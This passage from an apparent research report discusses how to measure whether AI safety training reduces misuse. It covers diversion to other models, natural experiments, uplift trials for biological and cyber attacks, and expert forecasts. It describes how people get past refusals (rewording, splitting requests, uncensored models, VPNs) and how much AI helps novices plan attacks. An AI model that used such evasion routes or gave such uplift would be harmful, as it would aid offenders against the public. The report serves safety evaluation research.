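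Researchers could also test the effect of safety training by using the timing of releases. After a new open-weight model appears, it takes some time for an uncensored version to become easy to install, and the delay varies from model to model. Researchers could count the malicious and ordinary applications built on each model before and after that date. If safety training deters people, the ratio of malicious to ordinary applications should rise after the date, and if it has no effect, the ratio should stay about the same. Researchers would have to use the date when an uncensored version first became easy to install, not when one first appeared on Hugging Face.

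Researchers could also learn from a sudden loss of supply. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account behind 936 of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face. Suppose those copies had been getting 10,000 downloads a week, and downloads of other copies of the same models then rose by 7,000 a week. Demand would have fallen by about 30%, at least for a while, even though substitutes were easy to find. Hugging Face could check this with its internal records, which allow it to exclude repeat and automated downloads. To learn whether misuse also fell, investigators would need to record which version of a model they find on offenders' computers and where the offenders got it.

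## Whether blocked users move to another model

Most comparisons so far count misuse of a single service or model, so they can't show how many blocked users go elsewhere. To find out, researchers need data on the places these users might go, which is usually the hardest data to get.

### The diversion ratio

Economists measure this kind of switching with the diversion ratio, the share of what one product loses that reappears at another. For misuse:

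diversion ratio = increase in misuse at the other service / decrease at the first

Suppose a service tightens its safeguards and misuse falls from 1,000 cases a month to 300, while misuse at a rival rises from 400 cases to 600. The first service lost 700 cases and the rival gained 200, so the diversion ratio is 200 / 700, or 29%. Total misuse fell from 1,400 cases to 900, or 36%, although the first service could report a fall of 70%.

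If the rival were the only alternative, and each case of misuse did the same harm on either service, the diversion ratio would equal the s × q term in the formula for the net reduction. Usually there are other alternatives, and nobody counts the misuse on some of them. If another 300 cases moved to models on people's own computers, the diversion ratio for all alternatives would be 500 / 700, or 71%, and total misuse would have fallen by only 14%.

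Diversion is also easy to miss when it is spread across many services. If the 200 cases were split evenly among 20 services that each had 400 cases a month, each service would gain 10. Random variation would typically move a monthly count of 400 by about 20 either way. Even the combined rise, from 8,000 to 8,200, could be due to chance.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) provides some of the first evidence on how users move between language models, using three months of traffic on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous Sonnet fell, but use of competing models did not obviously change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, its use grew quickly, with no obvious fall in the use of other models. Fradkin also found that popular apps each used a mix of models.

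People who misuse models may behave differently from these customers, most of whom were using programming or role-play apps, and a new release is not the same as a refusal. But if they are also loyal to a family of models, someone refused by one Claude model may first try another, which probably has similar safety training. Someone who already uses several companies' models can switch without looking for a new one.

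### Comparison groups that receive displaced users

In the example, a researcher might use the rival as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis. Misuse on the first service fell to 0.3 times its earlier level, while misuse at the rival rose to 1.5 times its earlier level. The estimated reduction would be 1 − 0.3 / 1.5, or 80%. This overstates the 70% reduction at the first service and is more than twice the 36% reduction in total misuse.

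The error grows as more people switch. If all 700 cases had moved to the rival, its count would have risen to 1,100 and the same calculation would give a reduction of 89%, even though total misuse would not have changed. Statisticians call a comparison group contaminated when the change under study also affects it.

A better comparison group is one that displaced users would not join. For a study of the limits on Grok, other tools for undressing people in photographs would be a poor choice because blocked users would probably switch to them. An unrelated kind of misuse, such as phishing, would be less affected by displaced users but also less likely to follow the same trends as the misuse being studied.

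Researchers also need an uncontaminated group to estimate the diversion ratio, because misuse may have been changing for other reasons. Suppose such a group shows that misuse would have fallen by 20% on both services without the new safeguards. The first service would have had 800 cases and the rival 320. The safeguards therefore removed 500 cases from the first service and added 280 to the rival, so the diversion ratio is 56%, not 29%, and the safeguards reduced total misuse by 20%, not 36%.

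### A new law and the end of MrDeepfakes

The most detailed study of displacement in this area is about websites for sharing NSII. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such images, shut down. Its operators said a critical service provider had cut them off permanently.

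Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on three other forums: 4chan and two they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They collected 48 weeks of activity, from November 2024 to September 2025, and treated the vote and the shutdown as a single event because they were so close together.

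They had no untouched forum to compare with, so they used a method called synthetic control, which builds a comparison group out of several imperfect ones. It works like this, with invented numbers for weekly posts:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (after the event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake subforum | 100 | 110 | 120 | 180 |
| Subforum X | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Subforum Y | 160 | 170 | 180 | 190 |
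| 75% of X + 25% of Y | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |

A mixture of three parts X to one part Y matches the deepfake subforum exactly in the first three weeks, although neither resembles it alone. A computer finds these weights using only data from before the event. The researchers then apply the same weights to the data from after the event, which gives an estimate of 130 posts in week 4 if the event had not happened. The subforum had 180, so the estimated effect is 50 posts.

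Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built their mixtures from subforums for other kinds of pornography on the same site. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation as if the event had affected each of the other subforums in turn. For each subforum, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. This prevents a subforum that the method never tracked well from looking as if it had changed. If the deepfake subforum has the largest of the 27 ratios, the p-value is 1/27, or 3.7%.

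These are their estimates of how posting changed:

| Site | Subforum | Change in weekly posts | Rank in placebo tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A | Fakes/AI/Deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 3.7% |
| Website B | AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 2.0% |
| Website B | Fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 53.5% |
| Website B | Celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 16.7% |
| 4chan | Adult Requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 10.0% |

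Website A also gained 111 newly active contributors a week, and Website B's AI-generated section gained 11. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown moved NSII between sites without suppressing it. They found no evidence that any of the sites was removing such images.

The null results on Website B matter as much as the rises because its users choose their own labels. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that some may have stopped using "Celebrities" or "Fakes" to avoid trouble. If people relabelled the same kind of picture, the AI-generated section would grow without any increase in NSII. The sections overlap, so adding up the changes wouldn't show whether NSII increased overall.

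On Website A, posts in the deepfake subforum began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, as the event date and found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. They suggest that users may have anticipated the American law. That is possible, but users are unlikely to have anticipated the loss of MrDeepfakes. Because the rise started before both events, it is weak evidence that either caused it.

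An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the vote, and posting didn't return to its earlier trend until about 19 May. Some boards may have recovered faster than others for reasons unrelated to the law, and the method can't distinguish that from an effect of the event. The placebo test included only ten boards, so the board's p-value of 10% was the lowest possible. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count it as significant for that reason, but by the same rule a p-value of 50% could count as significant in a study with a single comparison board.

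Subforums for other pornography also don't reflect improvements in AI. If image generators became better or easier to use in 2025, AI subforums would grow faster than the others regardless of what Congress did.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the rise in posts on Website A after MrDeepfakes closed had a cause other than displacement. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over its seven-year life, an average of about 134 a week. Website A alone gained 737 a week. Even if MrDeepfakes had been three times as busy as usual when it closed, the diversion ratio to Website A would be over 180%. Displacement alone can't produce a ratio above 100% unless people started posting much more after they moved.

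The study is therefore better evidence that NSII on these sites did not fall sharply than that the law or the shutdown increased it. It is also only indirectly relevant to safety training, because a law threatens people who publish images and a shutdown removes a place to share them, but neither affects the models that generate the images. A user who loses a forum can post the same file on another in minutes, but replacing a model that starts refusing means finding a different one, learning to use it and perhaps accepting worse pictures.

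An important exception is that many people never run a model themselves. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's Adult Requests board and found that 86% asked someone else to make NSII, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. People refused by a chatbot can ask a stranger instead, which takes no skill, and one volunteer with an uncensored model can serve many of them.

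### Two influence operations

Developers occasionally see what a refused user did next. In mid-October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The status report covered five of the six themes in the original plan. OpenAI concluded in its February 2026 report that the operation had gone ahead without its model.

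For this one operation, s was 1. The value of q is harder to judge. The campaign reached almost nobody, and by late November none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views. But the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments. Since the unit's work rarely attracted attention, this campaign's failure is little evidence that ChatGPT's help would have made a difference.

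The second case suggests the opposite. In June 2026, OpenAI described two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and draw cartoons about American technology policy. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators had to reach it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, even though capable Chinese models were available without one. ChatGPT refused some of their requests, including one for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, but they still used it for other work.

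OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose an American model. They may have wanted more natural English or been used to ChatGPT. But people who go to some trouble to use one model presumably expect the alternatives to be worse for their purpose, which would put q below 1.

Neither case can be used to estimate how often people switch. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it learned about the first only because the user came back. When a user doesn't return after a refusal, OpenAI can't tell whether they gave up or moved to another model.

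### When a model suddenly disappears

A sudden loss of access to a model gives researchers a rare chance to see whether users switch to another, especially when neither the users nor the developer chose the timing. Two prominent examples are Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026. No published study appears to have measured misuse during either, but several have measured ordinary use.

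Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing new software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Other measures of this group's output showed no clear change in those two days, and neither did the output of programmers who listed no organisation.

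People seem to have found ways around the ban quickly. On the first working day, VPNs' share of Italian Google searches was 52 percentage points above Kreitmeir and Raschky's synthetic-control estimate for Italy without the ban. Over the week, use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9%. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) also found a rise in searches for VPNs. Because people who evade a ban make its effect look smaller, they limited one version of their analysis to the first week of the ban.

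Most of these people were probably trying to get back to ChatGPT, so their evasion does not count as substitution, s. In the formula for the net reduction, it lowers b instead, because someone who gets around a block was never stopped. The closest equivalent for safety training is rewording a refused request. Without records of which model people used, a study that found no lasting fall in output could not distinguish evasion from substitution. The difference matters because a developer can try to prevent evasion of its own safeguards but can do little about a rival's model.

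The 2026 suspension provides better data on substitution because nobody could evade it with a VPN. On 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July.

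*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days. They used Claude Code, which can record which model helped with each pull request (a proposed change to a software project). The share of their pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9% during the suspension, when 74.6% named Claude Opus 4.8. If each request named only one model, Opus 4.8's share was at most 17.7% beforehand, so its gain equaled at least about 70% of Fable 5's loss.

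The programmers also got about as much done during the suspension. They each opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned. These counts include work done without Claude, so they would include the work of programmers who switched to another company's model. Hua used a control group of 8,908 programmers who never used Fable 5 to estimate that access to it raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

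For everyday programming, then, both s and q were close to 1, but there are good reasons not to assume the same for misuse. The programmers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could switch to a slightly weaker model in the same program with one click. Authors accepted their own work in 95% of the pull requests that Hua checked in detail, so acceptance was an easy standard to meet. An offender who needs the most capable model for a difficult attack may lose much more by switching. Programmers who moved to Opus 4.8 also stayed on Anthropic's service, where the company could still monitor and ban accounts.

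Only 26.9% of the programmers' pull requests named Fable 5 after it came back. The temporary block may have changed their habits permanently, but changes to the model could also explain the low share. Fable 5 returned with a weekly limit on use and passed some coding tasks to Opus 4.8, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the suspension.

That post also used OpenRouter traffic to look for movement between companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the Chinese company Z.ai's share rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days into the suspension, and a cheap and capable new model would have attracted users even without the suspension.

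Anthropic's traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens a week, while Z.ai's rose by about 2.1 trillion. Treating all of Z.ai's growth as diverted Anthropic traffic would give a diversion ratio of more than 600%, but the ratio cannot exceed 100%. At most a seventh of Z.ai's growth can have replaced lost Anthropic traffic, and the share may be close to zero.

Companies could still study misuse during the suspension from their own records. Anthropic could check whether the accounts it had flagged on Fable 5 made similar requests to Opus 4.8 after 12 June, and other developers could look for an unusual rise in the same kinds of misuse on their services. But three days of access may have been too short for much misuse to develop. The results would also come from a complete loss of access, which pushes every user to look for an alternative at once, whereas a refusal affects only some requests and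 the user can try again with different wording.

### OxyContin and coal gas

Other fields have studied what happens when someone makes a dangerous product harder to misuse. Two of the best-known cases appear to have had opposite results.

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that many Americans misused by crushing the pills. In 2010, its maker replaced them with a version that was hard to crush. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that OxyContin misuse then fell by about 40%. Someone who studied only OxyContin would have concluded that the change was a success.

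The new pills reached the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand, since the change should have mattered most where misuse was highest. Before 2010, states with high and low misuse had similar levels and trends in heroin deaths. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose fastest in the states with high misuse. Each percentage-point fall in the rate of OxyContin misuse led to an estimated 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. A fall in deaths from other opioids largely offset the rise in heroin deaths, leaving no net change in overdose deaths.

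Even partial substitution could cancel the benefit, because heroin is more dangerous than the pills. In a small survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, 33% of OxyContin users said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs. In the terms used for AI models, q was well above 1 for users who moved to heroin, and it could also be well above 1 for offenders who move to an uncensored model.

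The long-run effect may be better. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pills might also prevent people from starting to misuse opioids. Safety training could do the same if some people who would have started misusing a mainstream chatbot never look for another model. A study that follows only people who already misuse models would miss this effect.

Household gas in Britain once contained enough carbon monoxide to be lethal, and it was a common means of suicide. Suppliers began to remove the poison in 1958. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (2021), a systematic review, gives these rates per 100,000 people:

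| | Gas suicides | All suicides |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 | 10.4 | 24.15 |
| England and Wales, 1970–71 | 1.75 | 16.15 |
| Scotland, 1962 | 4.21 | 9.10 |
| Scotland, 1975 | 0.21 | 8.16 |

In England and Wales, gas suicides fell by 8.65 and all suicides by 8.0, so suicides by other means rose by 0.65. If all of that rise was substitution, the diversion ratio was about 8%. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 4.0 and suicides by other means rose by 3.06, which gives a ratio of about 77% on the same assumption.

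The Scottish figures cover a longer period, and suicides by other means may have been rising anyway. The English result is also uncertain, because another estimate in the same review puts the rise in suicides by other means in England and Wales at 28%, which would make the diversion ratio about 45%. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides* instead gives the usual account, that the British decline happened without a compensating increase. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that after 13 countries made household gas safer, suicides by other means rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three.

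Some substitution therefore seems to have been common, but it was far from complete in England and Wales, where suicides fell by about a third. A less lethal alternative can save lives even if people switch. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports that in Western Samoa, suicides rose and fell with the availability of a highly toxic pesticide, but suicide attempts did not. People still attempted suicide, but by less lethal means, so s may have been high while q was low.

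### What makes substitution likely

The two precedents differ most clearly in how long the motive lasted. People addicted to opioids needed a drug every day and had time to find another source. Many suicidal crises pass, so a small obstacle at the right moment can save a life. The Chinese influence operation resembles the first case, since its staff had a job to do, colleagues to help and weeks to finish. A teenager who is angry with a classmate for an evening is closer to the second, and a refusal may be enough to stop them.

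Whether blocked users move also depends on how easy it is to switch. The programmers who lost Fable 5 had Opus 4.8 in the same program. Switching is harder for an offender who uses only one chatbot and has never heard of an uncensored model, but it gets easier if they belong to a forum where people recommend tools or take requests, as on 4chan. When a well-known service tightens its safeguards, everyone affected may also learn where else to go from news coverage and other users' complaints.

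The quality of the alternative determines q, which can vary independently of s. A small model on a laptop may write an insulting poem or a routine phishing email as well as the best closed model, but a weaker model may fail at a long, difficult attack on a well-defended network. However, a substitute that is worse for the offender is not always less harmful to others, as heroin deaths showed.

Given these factors, substitution is probably high for organised fraud and state-run operations, and lower for impulsive misuse by people acting alone. This prediction rests on analogies and a few cases, and there is too little evidence on AI models to quantify it.

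Developers could test this by tracking people across services. Two companies could give a trusted third party scrambled versions of their users' payment details or phone numbers, so that it could match accounts without revealing who owned them. Suppose the first company refuses requests from 1,000 people, and 150 of them start making similar requests on the second company's service within a month. In a matched group of 1,000 people who made such requests but had not yet been refused, 40 do the same. The first company might have such a group because it was adding a new safeguard to accounts in random order. The refusals then caused 11% of the people refused to switch to the second service (15% minus 4%).

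This would still miss anyone who moved to a model on their own computer or opened an account under different details, so 11% would be a lower limit on s. Researchers could also interview convicted offenders about what they did after a refusal. Investigators who record the models on an offender's devices could also record when each was first used. If uncensored models usually appear within days of a refusal, substitution is probably fast. If most offenders' devices hold records from only one mainstream chatbot, the people it refused may have had fewer alternatives than one would expect from the number of available models.

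## Misuse too rare to count

All the comparisons so far require enough cases of misuse to measure a difference. Developers use some of their strongest safeguards to try to prevent attacks that could kill hundreds or thousands of people, such as the release of a pathogen. These attacks are so rare that a natural experiment would almost certainly not detect a safeguard's effect on their number, even if the effect were large.

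### How many attacks a comparison would need

Suppose a safeguard halves the number of attacks, and researchers compare two periods of equal length, one with the safeguard and one without. About a third of the attacks will fall in the period with the safeguard. If the safeguard made no difference, about half would. To tell these apart, the researchers need a total of N attacks, where

N = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3)) / (1/2 − 1/3)]²

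The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the halving, which is called its power. The total needed is just over 68 attacks, or about 46 without the safeguard and 23 with it.

A service with 1,000 cases of misuse a week would reach 46 cases in about eight hours. With two attacks a year, each period of the study would have to last 23 years. Models, safeguards, policing and politics would all change many times before the study ended.

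A safeguard that stopped every attack would be easier to detect, with each period lasting about four years. But safety training can't stop attacks that never involved a model. If a fifth of attacks depend on AI, and safety training halves that fifth, the total falls by only 10%. Detecting this would take about 1,490 attacks without the safeguard and 1,340 with it, or roughly 745 years for each period. These figures also assume that attacks are independent, but wars and copycats make them cluster, so a real study would need even more attacks.

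Counting attacks may not measure the harm well either, because one attack could kill more people than all the others combined.

### What an absence of attacks can show

If attacks happen at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). This drops to 5% when r × n is about 3, so after n years without an attack, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/n.

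No known epidemic has begun with a chatbot's help in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about three such epidemics every four years, which is high enough to be consistent with nearly everyone's view of the risk.

Expert estimates of the risk are far lower. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The chance of four years without such an epidemic is 98.8% at the lower rate and 94.2% at the higher one, so those four years favour the lower rate by only 1.05 to 1. It would take about 250 years without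 such an epidemic to favour it by 20 to 1.

The lack of such attacks is weak evidence that safeguards work and equally weak evidence that models are harmless, because effective safeguards, unhelpful models or luck would each probably have led to four years without one.

### Uplift trials

Researchers can instead measure how much AI helps people with the kinds of task an attacker would have to do. In a typical uplift trial, they randomly assign volunteers to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone, then compare the groups' results.

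Three large studies concern biological and similar weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) set novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) asked non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which writers had used AI, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

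The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a trial on hacking from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested novices and more technical people on three simulated attacks.

| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Main result for AI users (95% interval) | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
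| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Separate filters off |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) | On |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Internet only | Plans passed the threshold for "material uplift" in one domain of four, radiological | Tested before release, then again with added safeguards |
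| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | No AI | On the easiest attack, completion was 18 points higher for novices and 5 for technical people; estimates mostly not significant | On |

The biology results differ mainly because they come from different tasks. AI helped novices a great deal with written problems, including in the UK institute's own tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and a novice may not notice when a model is wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

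However, the laboratory trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. The interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a fall of three-quarters to a 2.6-fold rise. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial faced the rare-event problem on a small scale. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

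Uplift results also go out of date quickly. Hardly anyone in the hacking trial completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, with little human guidance and for less than $20 in total. When an agent does most of the work, an attack depends less on the user's skill and more on whether the agent refuses, so refusals could now prevent more attacks than they would have in 2025.

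### What the trials show about safeguards

These trials mostly measure the effect of having AI, not of its safeguards. In the hacking trial, half the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. In the computer-based biology study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards. Refusals seem to have delayed people more often than they stopped them, but neither study included a comparison group that used the same models without refusals.

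Comparing trials with safeguards on and off wouldn't solve this, because the trials used different tasks and models. The laboratory trial also left some safeguards in place, since it switched off only the separate filters.

Gupta and colleagues came closer to a direct test. To cross their threshold, a model had to improve plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the rating scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. After the model crossed the threshold for radiological plans, its developer, Amazon, trained it further on the problem and updated its filters. In a second round of tests, the model no longer crossed the threshold.

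This is encouraging but hard to interpret. Amazon changed the training and the filters together, so the result can't be credited to safety training alone. A fall from 11% of the scale to 9% would change the verdict from passing to failing, so the two verdicts don't show how large the effect was. A result that researchers retest because it was high will also tend to be lower the second time, even if nothing has changed.

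A better trial would have three groups: one with only the internet, one with a safety-trained model, and one with the same model without that training (a "helpful-only" model). Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial that used both kinds of model. Suppose 10% of people complete a task with the internet alone, 15% with the safety-trained model and 30% with the helpful-only model. The helpful-only model adds 20 percentage points, and safety training removes 15 of them, or 75% of the uplift. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 30%, researchers would need about 120 people in each group, but the laboratory trial had at most 77.

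Such a trial should keep every other safeguard the same, because the effect of one safeguard can be mistaken for the effect of another. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested whether adding a safeguard to biology assistants made them better at separating risky requests from harmless ones. In the two setups that looked selective, the selectivity came from the model provider's own safeguards, not the added one.

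### Volunteers and attackers

Even a perfect three-group trial would estimate the effect of safety training only on cooperative volunteers. Most differences between them and a determined attacker make safeguards look more effective in the trial than they would be in practice. Volunteers use only the models the researchers allow, while an attacker can spend months rewording requests, download an uncensored model or recruit someone with the missing skill. In the laboratory trial, participants worked in four-hour sessions and could not email anyone for advice.

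Other differences have the opposite effect. An attacker may give up or never ask for fear that a refused request will bring the police, but a volunteer has no reason to worry about this. Volunteers may also be better at using AI than many attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most uplift studies will recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI. Everyone in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

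A trial could come closer to real misuse by paying participants for success, giving them weeks instead of hours, and letting them use any other model they can find. Researchers would then measure refusals and also some of the switching between models. But the participants would still be research volunteers, and no ethical trial can reproduce a real attacker's intent to kill.

### Developers' records

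Developers can count attempts that never become attacks. If a company logs 500 serious requests for help with mass-casualty weapons in a year, it has far more data than anyone could get by counting attacks. The difficulty is converting attempts into attacks:

attacks prevented = attempts stopped × (chance of an attack with the model's help − chance of an attack after a refusal)

If the difference between the two chances is 1 in 100, stopping 500 attempts a year prevents five attacks a year. If it is 1 in 10,000, stopping them prevents one attack every 20 years. Logs aren't enough to tell which is closer, because estimating those chances would require a record of attacks that followed from similar requests. Detection bias also affects the count of attempts.

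When an intervention succeeds, it is also impossible to know what would have happened without it. InternetUA's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026) describes a man in Florida who told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to abduct and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, the police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty. The arrest may well have saved her life, but nobody can know whether he would have acted.

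Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that links misuse of AI to malicious cyber activity. The same idea could work for physical attacks if developers recorded refusals and police later told them which of the refused users had gone on to buy materials or attempt an attack. Even rare matches would help replace guesses about the conversion rate.

### Documented plots

Plots are more common than successful attacks, and investigators can often recover a suspect's conversations. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, 2026). In one case, police accused a Montreal teenager of planning a school attack.

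Eleven plots in 22 months is six a year. At that rate, the 46 plots needed for the first period of a comparison would take nearly eight years to accumulate. The annual number would probably rise meanwhile, whatever happened to safeguards, because more people are using chatbots for everything.

The use of a chatbot in a plot also doesn't show that the plotters needed it. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that members of a cell aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. They might have found the same information with a search engine. Cambridge researchers found stronger signs of practical benefit when they interviewed Boko Haram militants, who said the group was using chatbots to make its explosives more powerful and improve its tactics. But the militants may have exaggerated.

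Plots are most useful as case studies of how people respond to refusals. For each one, investigators could record what each model refused, what the suspect did next and whether its answers were correct. Twelve well-documented plots can't be used to estimate a rate, but they could show whether plotters typically give up after one refusal or after fifty. These cases would still leave out people who gave up so early that nobody investigated them.

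### Expert estimates

When data is scarce, researchers can ask experts for numerical estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live flu virus. The median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when the scenario included safeguards against jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's refusals) and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

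Taking the estimates at face value, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89%. That figure combines the effects of AI safeguards and DNA screening, which works whichever model a person uses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. A more useful survey question would cover safety training alone, with every other measure held constant.

Two later results indicate roughly how reliable the estimates are. Most of the panel expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In a separate survey about the laboratory trial, forecasters expected 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. Forecasters had underestimated how fast models would improve and probably overestimated how much they would help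 novices.

Estimates can improve as evidence arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of epidemic risk after seeing the trial's results. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, an epidemic would be about twice as likely. This is one of the few attempts to connect trial results to actual attacks. Because the later forecasts drew on the trial's results, a study should not count the trial and those forecasts as independent evidence.

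### From common misuse to rare misuse

Fraud, sexual images and ordinary hacking are common enough to study with natural experiments, and there are some good reasons to apply the results to mass-casualty attacks, which are too rare to study this way. The same models receive both kinds of request, and people get past refusals in similar ways, such as by rewording a request or dividing it into innocent-looking parts. A safeguard that casual users can get past is also unlikely to stop a terrorist who keeps trying.

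The same people may also move from one kind of misuse to the other. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Boko Haram's use of AI remains conventional, but that some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. The Cambridge study's author treats this as a warning about chemical and biological weapons. A group that already knows how to get AI help with explosives would not have to learn to evade refusals from scratch.

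The case against is that motives, skills and substitutes differ. Fraudsters want money and can switch to another scam if one becomes too difficult, whereas someone committed to a particular attack may keep trying for years. Good substitutes are also scarcer for advanced biology than for scam emails, so q (their relative harm) is probably lower for biological attacks. Persistence makes safeguards less effective against rare misuse than against common misuse, while the scarcity of good substitutes makes them more effective, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

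Obstacles unrelated to AI also matter more for rare attacks. A scammer can send a message as soon as a model has written it, but someone with a perfect plan for a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A refusal may therefore stop someone who would have failed anyway.

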